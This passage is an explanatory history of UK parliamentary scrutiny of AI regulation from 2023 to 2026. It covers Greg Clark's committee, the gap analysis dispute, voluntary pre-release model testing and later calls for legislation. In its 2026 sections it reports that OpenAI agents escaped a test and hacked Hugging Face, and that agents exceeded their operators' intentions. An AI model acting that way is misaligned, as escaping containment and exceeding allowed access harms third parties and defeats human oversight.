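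She never explained how the one-clause bill would harm innovation. Her example of a harmful law was the EU's AI Act, which puts obligations on companies, whereas the due-regard duty would apply only to regulators. The duty also would not require anyone to predict what the next models could do, since the government had already published the principles and was asking regulators to follow them. Her better argument was that Parliament's time is limited and that it made little sense to pass a minor AI law shortly before a major one.

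The point about speed was stronger than Clark acknowledged. Parliament was dissolved less than seven months after the King's Speech, so a bill that took a year, the average time, would not have passed. A bill with a single uncontroversial clause might have passed more quickly, though MPs and peers could have tried to add to it.

The AI Safety Institute was an achievement, but it tested the most powerful models and had no role in supervising a landlord's screening software or an employer's recruitment tool. It also depended on the companies' goodwill. Clifford had told the committee in November that the testing agreement was not binding and that companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow". When Donelan cited their cooperation as proof of good faith, Clark quoted Mandy Rice-Davies, a witness in a trial arising from the Profumo scandal of the 1960s, "they would say that, wouldn't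 they?" He asked Donelan whether she saw the risk that large companies would welcome rules that kept out smaller rivals. She said she did, and that her policy was not to shut smaller companies out.

### The unpublished gap analysis

Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked Donelan whether the government had begun the gap analysis. She said such work was a core part of the central risk function, and that officials spoke to regulators regularly. Clark asked whether she would publish it. Donelan replied that the government had not done it "as formally as you are identifying". When he asked whether it should, she said any single analysis might be out of date within months.

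Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, added that officials were nonetheless going through all the regulators systematically. Clark compared the problem to the Covid pandemic, from which governments had learned to prepare for threats they could not predict. He asked whether, if the work was systematic, the department could share it and keep it updated. Munby said there might "come a point" when it was appropriate to share more.

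Munby also gave the most substantial answer on regulators' powers. British regulators mostly work under laws that specify outcomes, so the method a company uses matters less. Data protection law, for instance, already requires fairness whether a clerk or an algorithm handles the data. Companies needed guidance on how to comply when they used AI. Some regulators first thought they needed new powers, then changed their minds as they learned more. Munby said that if officials had found three clear gaps, they would have acted on them.

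This is a good reason to expect fewer gaps than Clark did, but it does not explain why the department could not publish its findings. Without those findings, neither the committee nor the public could tell whether the regulators had adequate powers or whether officials had missed something. Donelan's objection that the analysis would date quickly was weak, since Clark had suggested updating it.

Clark also asked who decided which regulators could join the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the government had just given £2 million. Donelan confirmed that the forum chose its own members. Its four members were among the regulators best equipped to deal with AI, so the money was unlikely to do much for the smaller regulators the committee was most worried about.

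### Disagreement on the committee

Stephen Metcalfe told Donelan that the government had been right to leave AI legislation out of the King's Speech. "Everyone has been running around going, 'Legislate, legislate', but what?" he said. He had been present in July when the committee agreed to call for a bill, but in November he had doubted that members still agreed on the need for one. He cited a lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had told them on a visit that existing law covered almost everything.

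The due-regard duty was a simple answer to his question, but the question was a fair criticism of the rest of the proposal, because the committee had never said which powers were missing or which regulators needed them. Clark would presumably have replied that only the government could find out, which was why the committee had asked for a gap analysis. Still, Metcalfe's change of position made it harder for Clark to present the bill as the settled view of the whole committee.

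### The government's written replies

The government's formal reply to the interim report had come out on 16 November, between the two hearings, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *First Special Report* (2023). According to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*, ministers agreed with the Twelve Challenges but wanted to learn more about AI's capabilities and risks rather than rush to legislate. They pointed to the summit, the new institute and the central risk function. Bristows, another law firm, judged in its *AI Governance Update* that much of the reply repeated earlier announcements.

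Clark had written to Donelan about AI governance on 10 November, two days after the hearing with Mian. UK Parliament lists her reply as dated 24 November and published on 6 December. It evidently did not settle the question of the gap analysis, because at a hearing a week later Clark was still asking her to publish one. Donelan also used that hearing to postpone the reply to the white paper consultation until the new year, though ministers had promised it by the end of 2023.

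In February 2024, Donelan's department, DSIT, published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It again declined to legislate immediately, but examined the case for new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. *No AI law for now but recognition that it may be needed*, in Privacy Laws & Business, reported that the government had recognised for the first time that binding requirements might be necessary for these developers. Computer Weekly noted the government's view that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems. Ministers also asked key regulators to publish plans by 30 April setting out the AI risks in their fields, their current expertise and how they would regulate AI over the next year.

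In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, Clark said he was pleased that a gap analysis "will now take place". Less than two months earlier, Donelan had argued against doing one formally. Clark also welcomed the acknowledgement that a law might be needed in future, "as our interim Report suggested may be the case".

That was a generous description of what the committee had asked for. In August it had wanted a bill in the session that began in November, with at least a due-regard duty on regulators. The government was now considering obligations on a handful of companies building the most powerful models, with no date set. Clark did not mention the due-regard duty in his statement.

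## The final report, Clark's departure and what followed

### The last week of the Parliament

On 22 May 2024 Rishi Sunak called a general election for 4 July. Parliament had two more sitting days, and the committee agreed its final report on AI on the first of them, 23 May. The published text has at least one sign of haste. Members wrote that applications for a government training scheme "closed on 31 May", which was still eight days away. They had probably expected to publish in June.

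On Friday 24 May Clark announced that he would not stand again. West Kent Radio's *Greg Clark to Stand Down* called this a surprise, because he had previously said he would fight the election. The BBC's *Greg Clark to stand down as Tunbridge Wells MP* gave no reason for his decision but quoted his letter to his constituency chairman, in which he said he was "proud and grateful" to have spoken for the area in the Commons and added, "I feel we have got things done." Tracey Crouch, who had questioned several of the AI inquiry's witnesses, also left Parliament at the election.

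The committee published its report on 28 May. Parliament dissolved two days later, and Clark ceased to be an MP that day, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Greg Clark*. Ministers had spent the winter turning down his request for a bill, but he was generous to them in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press release, which carried the nearest he came to a farewell on AI. He said the outgoing government had been "active and forward-looking on AI" and had gathered a talented group of advisers, and he described the report as an agenda for the next government.

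### A conditional call for legislation

In August 2023 the committee had asked for an AI bill within weeks. In May 2024 it asked only that the next government "stand ready" to legislate if existing laws, regulators' work and AI companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

The committee never directly explained the change, but the report contains two possible reasons. There was "no longer time" to change any regulator's powers before the election, and members said they had tried to reflect how little anyone knew about how AI would develop and whether its hypothetical risks would become real.

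The parliamentary calendar explains why the committee stopped asking Sunak's government for a bill, but not why the next government should wait. The committee's argument from uncertainty was close to the one Michelle Donelan had used against Clark in December. Uncertainty is also a poor reason to drop the due-regard duty, which did not depend on forecasts about AI. The committee mentioned the duty when describing the debate but left it out of its recommendations on legislation.

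Evidence from regulators may have helped soften the committee's position. All four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum had told the inquiry that they were well placed to deal with AI, though this was little evidence that smaller regulators were too. Even Melanie Dawes, the head of Ofcom, wanted a government team to look for gaps between regulators.

The committee asked the next government to finish the gap analysis and publish the results as soon as possible. It said that if the analysis showed regulators needed new powers, ministers should introduce legislation early enough for Parliament to pass it soon after the election.

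The committee also wanted ministers to say what would make them legislate. In February the government had said it would act on the most capable models if it was not confident that all the companies would carry out their voluntary commitments, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Ministers would judge for themselves whether that point had come, so they could keep saying they were ready to legislate without ever doing so. The committee asked for more definite criteria, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. It also asked for a quarterly review, laid before Parliament, of whether AI had met those criteria, so ministers would have had to justify inaction regularly.

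In his summary, Clark said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if "any of the many regulators lack the statutory powers to be effective". This was narrower than the report's condition, which also covered AI companies failing to keep their promises, and there was already some evidence of that.

### Access to unreleased models

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies had agreed to let governments test their next models. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists nine of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and says agencies in ten countries and the European Union would test models before and after release. Sunak said the new AI Safety Institute would be able to assess the next generation "before they're deployed next year". UKTN (2023) could not tell at the time whether the agreement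 was binding, but Matt Clifford told the committee a week later that it was not.

Emran Mian had told the committee that governments should do their own tests because AI companies, though already testing their models, were under commercial pressure to release them quickly and would be "marking their own homework". The institute had no power to stop a release and declined to certify any system as safe. Its value therefore depended largely on seeing a model early enough for the developer to fix any problems the institute found.

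In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release. According to the committee's account of the article, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. When MPs asked Donelan in the Commons that month which models the institute would test before release, she did not confirm any. On 20 May the institute published results for five models, all already publicly available. This was consistent with Politico's report but did not prove it, because the institute might have kept any tests of unreleased models confidential.

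In the report, the committee said that the lack of access, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission. It asked the government to disclose which models the institute had tested before release, what it had found, and whether developers had made changes or declined to. It also said ministers should name any company that had refused access and give the company's reasons.

The press release was less careful, referring to developers that "refused pre-access to their models" in breach of the Bletchley agreement, although Politico had reported only that three companies had not yet given access. Clark wanted the next government to name any developers "who do not submit their models", which would also cover a company that had only delayed. Publicity was almost the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and companies that cared about their reputation for safety had some reason to fear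 it.

The story was also relevant to whether to legislate, because part of ministers' test for a new law was whether they were confident that "all relevant parties" were keeping their commitments. They could hardly be confident of that if three of the leading developers were not carrying out the agreement.

On 21 May, two days before the committee agreed its report, 16 companies made further voluntary commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. They promised to assess the risks of their models and not to develop or release a system if they could not sufficiently reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading the international report on AI safety agreed at Bletchley, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

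### Ten million pounds for the regulators

In February 2024 the government had announced £10 million to build up regulators' expertise in AI, a sum the committee called "clearly insufficient". Split equally among the 14 regulators whom ministers had asked for AI plans, it would give each roughly £714,000, which the committee calculated was about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

The comparison does not show how much money the regulators needed, because turnover measures Microsoft's size. The committee did not estimate the cost of supervising AI. Dawes had given more useful evidence. She said that the Treasury had held Ofcom's budget cap flat in cash terms for many years, and that if ministers wanted Ofcom to do more on AI, "we would need new resources". The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics in public office, had also found that tight budgets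 limited how quickly some regulators could respond to AI.

The committee recommended more public money and asked the next government to consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry. Company fees already funded Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. But because the Treasury capped Ofcom's spending, a levy would not have helped Ofcom much unless the Treasury also raised the cap.

### Press coverage

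The Press Association's story on 28 May, which LBC ran as *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024), led with regulators' funding. It quoted Clark's worry that regulators were under-resourced "compared to the finance that major developers can command", and his call to name companies that did not submit their models. With the election campaign under way, the story also reported the committee's demand for "stringent enforcement action" against online platforms that hosted deepfakes meant to influence voters. Donelan's department replied that it was improving regulators' skills as part of a £100 million package.

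Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* concentrated on the law instead. Computer Weekly asked the department whether the institute had tested all the models that companies had promised to provide, but got no answer. It also noted that the Ada Lovelace Institute had already carried out its own gap analysis in July 2023. The researchers found that "large swathes" of the economy had little or no regulation that would cover AI. No regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, for instance, and an uneven network of bodies covered education and policing. Four months after that study, Mian told the committee that the government had seen no evidence of regulators lacking powers. The study did not refute him, because a field with no regulator is a different problem from a regulator with too few powers, but it did suggest that ministers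 were asking too narrow a question.

### The Labour government's reply

Labour won the election. In September 2024 the Commons elected Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, as the committee's new chair. UK Parliament published the government's reply to Clark's final report on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report, a delay partly due to the election.

Ministers went further on legislation than the committee had asked. Tom Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, reports that they planned a law binding the developers of the most capable models and expected a consultation in spring 2025. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the government agreed with the committee that AI-specific legislation was required, but the committee had said only that ministers should be ready to legislate. Labour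 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its election manifesto, so the plan did not originate with Clark's report.

Ministers were less forthcoming about the committee's other requests. They said existing regulators were usually best placed to deal with AI in their own fields, and promised to give them the right expertise and resources. Whittaker's summary of the reply includes no promise to publish the gap analysis or quarterly reviews, no figure for the extra money, and no mention of a levy.

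The request to name uncooperative companies also failed. Ministers said the AI Safety Institute was working with several developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive. They promised to establish the institute's role in an Act of Parliament, but that role would still be to lead "voluntary collaboration" with developers, so the Act would not have compelled a company to hand over a model.

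The committee had more success with the standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms. Three months after Clark criticised it as voluntary and little used, the government said it would make it compulsory for its own departments. The committee then asked ministers to extend it, from January 2025, to every public body that a department sponsors. The Labour government replied that the rollout was well under way in central departments and a priority group of about 85 other bodies, but it only recommended the standard to the wider public sector.

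### Voluntary testing after 2024

The companies did begin to give governments access to more of their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government access to major new models before release, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* reported. The British and American institutes had already agreed to work together, and later that year they published joint results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The specific complaint in Politico's story had therefore become less serious within months of Clark's departure, at least for those two companies, though their cooperation remained voluntary.

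In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to security. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that they also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The government was now seeking business with a company whose models the institute was supposed to test. This gave ministers another reason to avoid a public quarrel over access to its models, though it did not make the tests unreliable.

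### Pressure for a law in 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, on 4 September, Onwurah asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering "additional statutory requirements" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked what companies had to report after such an incident.

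In the same letter, Onwurah asked how the government had assessed what she considered a clear conflict of interest involving Clifford, who had defended the government's approach before Clark's committee in 2023. Anthropic had appointed him to what she called a "global lobbying role", and he intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI.

Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported cases in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. But he remained reluctant to legislate. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier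 AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that around the same time he told an audience at the Labour conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, said that Narayan was overstating this, because copyright owners generally have to enforce their rights by suing. The argument also did not cover models that companies train abroad and offer to British users.

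MPs and peers meanwhile found the kind of gaps that Clark had wanted ministers to look for. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, described the law on AI as "patchy and confused". The report found that many regulators dealt with some of the harms, but no single body coordinated them, and people harmed by AI could be left without redress. In 2024 Clark's committee had proposed that a steering committee of officials and regulators should be able to direct regulators where their responsibilities overlapped.

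### "Guardrails for growth"

Byrne's committee, which examines a new department covering business, science and trade, opened its own inquiry into AI in October 2026. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe the safety concerns that had led them to leave. They then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning the institute and government officials. Byrne's committee published its first report on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing, whereas Clark's inquiry had taken 19 months to reach its final report.

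*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including a "lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee said voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that the institute would see a model before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act if the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety. Other gaps concerned independent checks on companies' safety claims and the power to restrict or halt a model's use.

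Byrne's committee shared the concern about access in Clark's final report but wanted more done about it. Clark's committee had proposed naming companies that withheld their models, and legislating if voluntary commitments failed. Byrne's committee called for targeted laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Unlike the due-regard duty, this duty would apply to the companies themselves. The committee also worried about what developers did with models before releasing them. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent an accident inside the company, such as an agent escaping during training.

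The incidents of 2026 gave Byrne's committee ample reason to reach its conclusions independently, so the similarity between the reports does not show that Clark influenced the later one.

On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister earlier that year, appeared before the Liaison Committee. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Burnham read from a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He set out four principles: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, and he credited Sunak with establishing the institute.

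Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report, but asked whether the companies would accept them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been speaking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was needed. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, presented his statement as an appeal for countries to act together. Burnham planned to pursue the principles through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". At the start of December 2026, the institute still had no legal right to see a model before its release.
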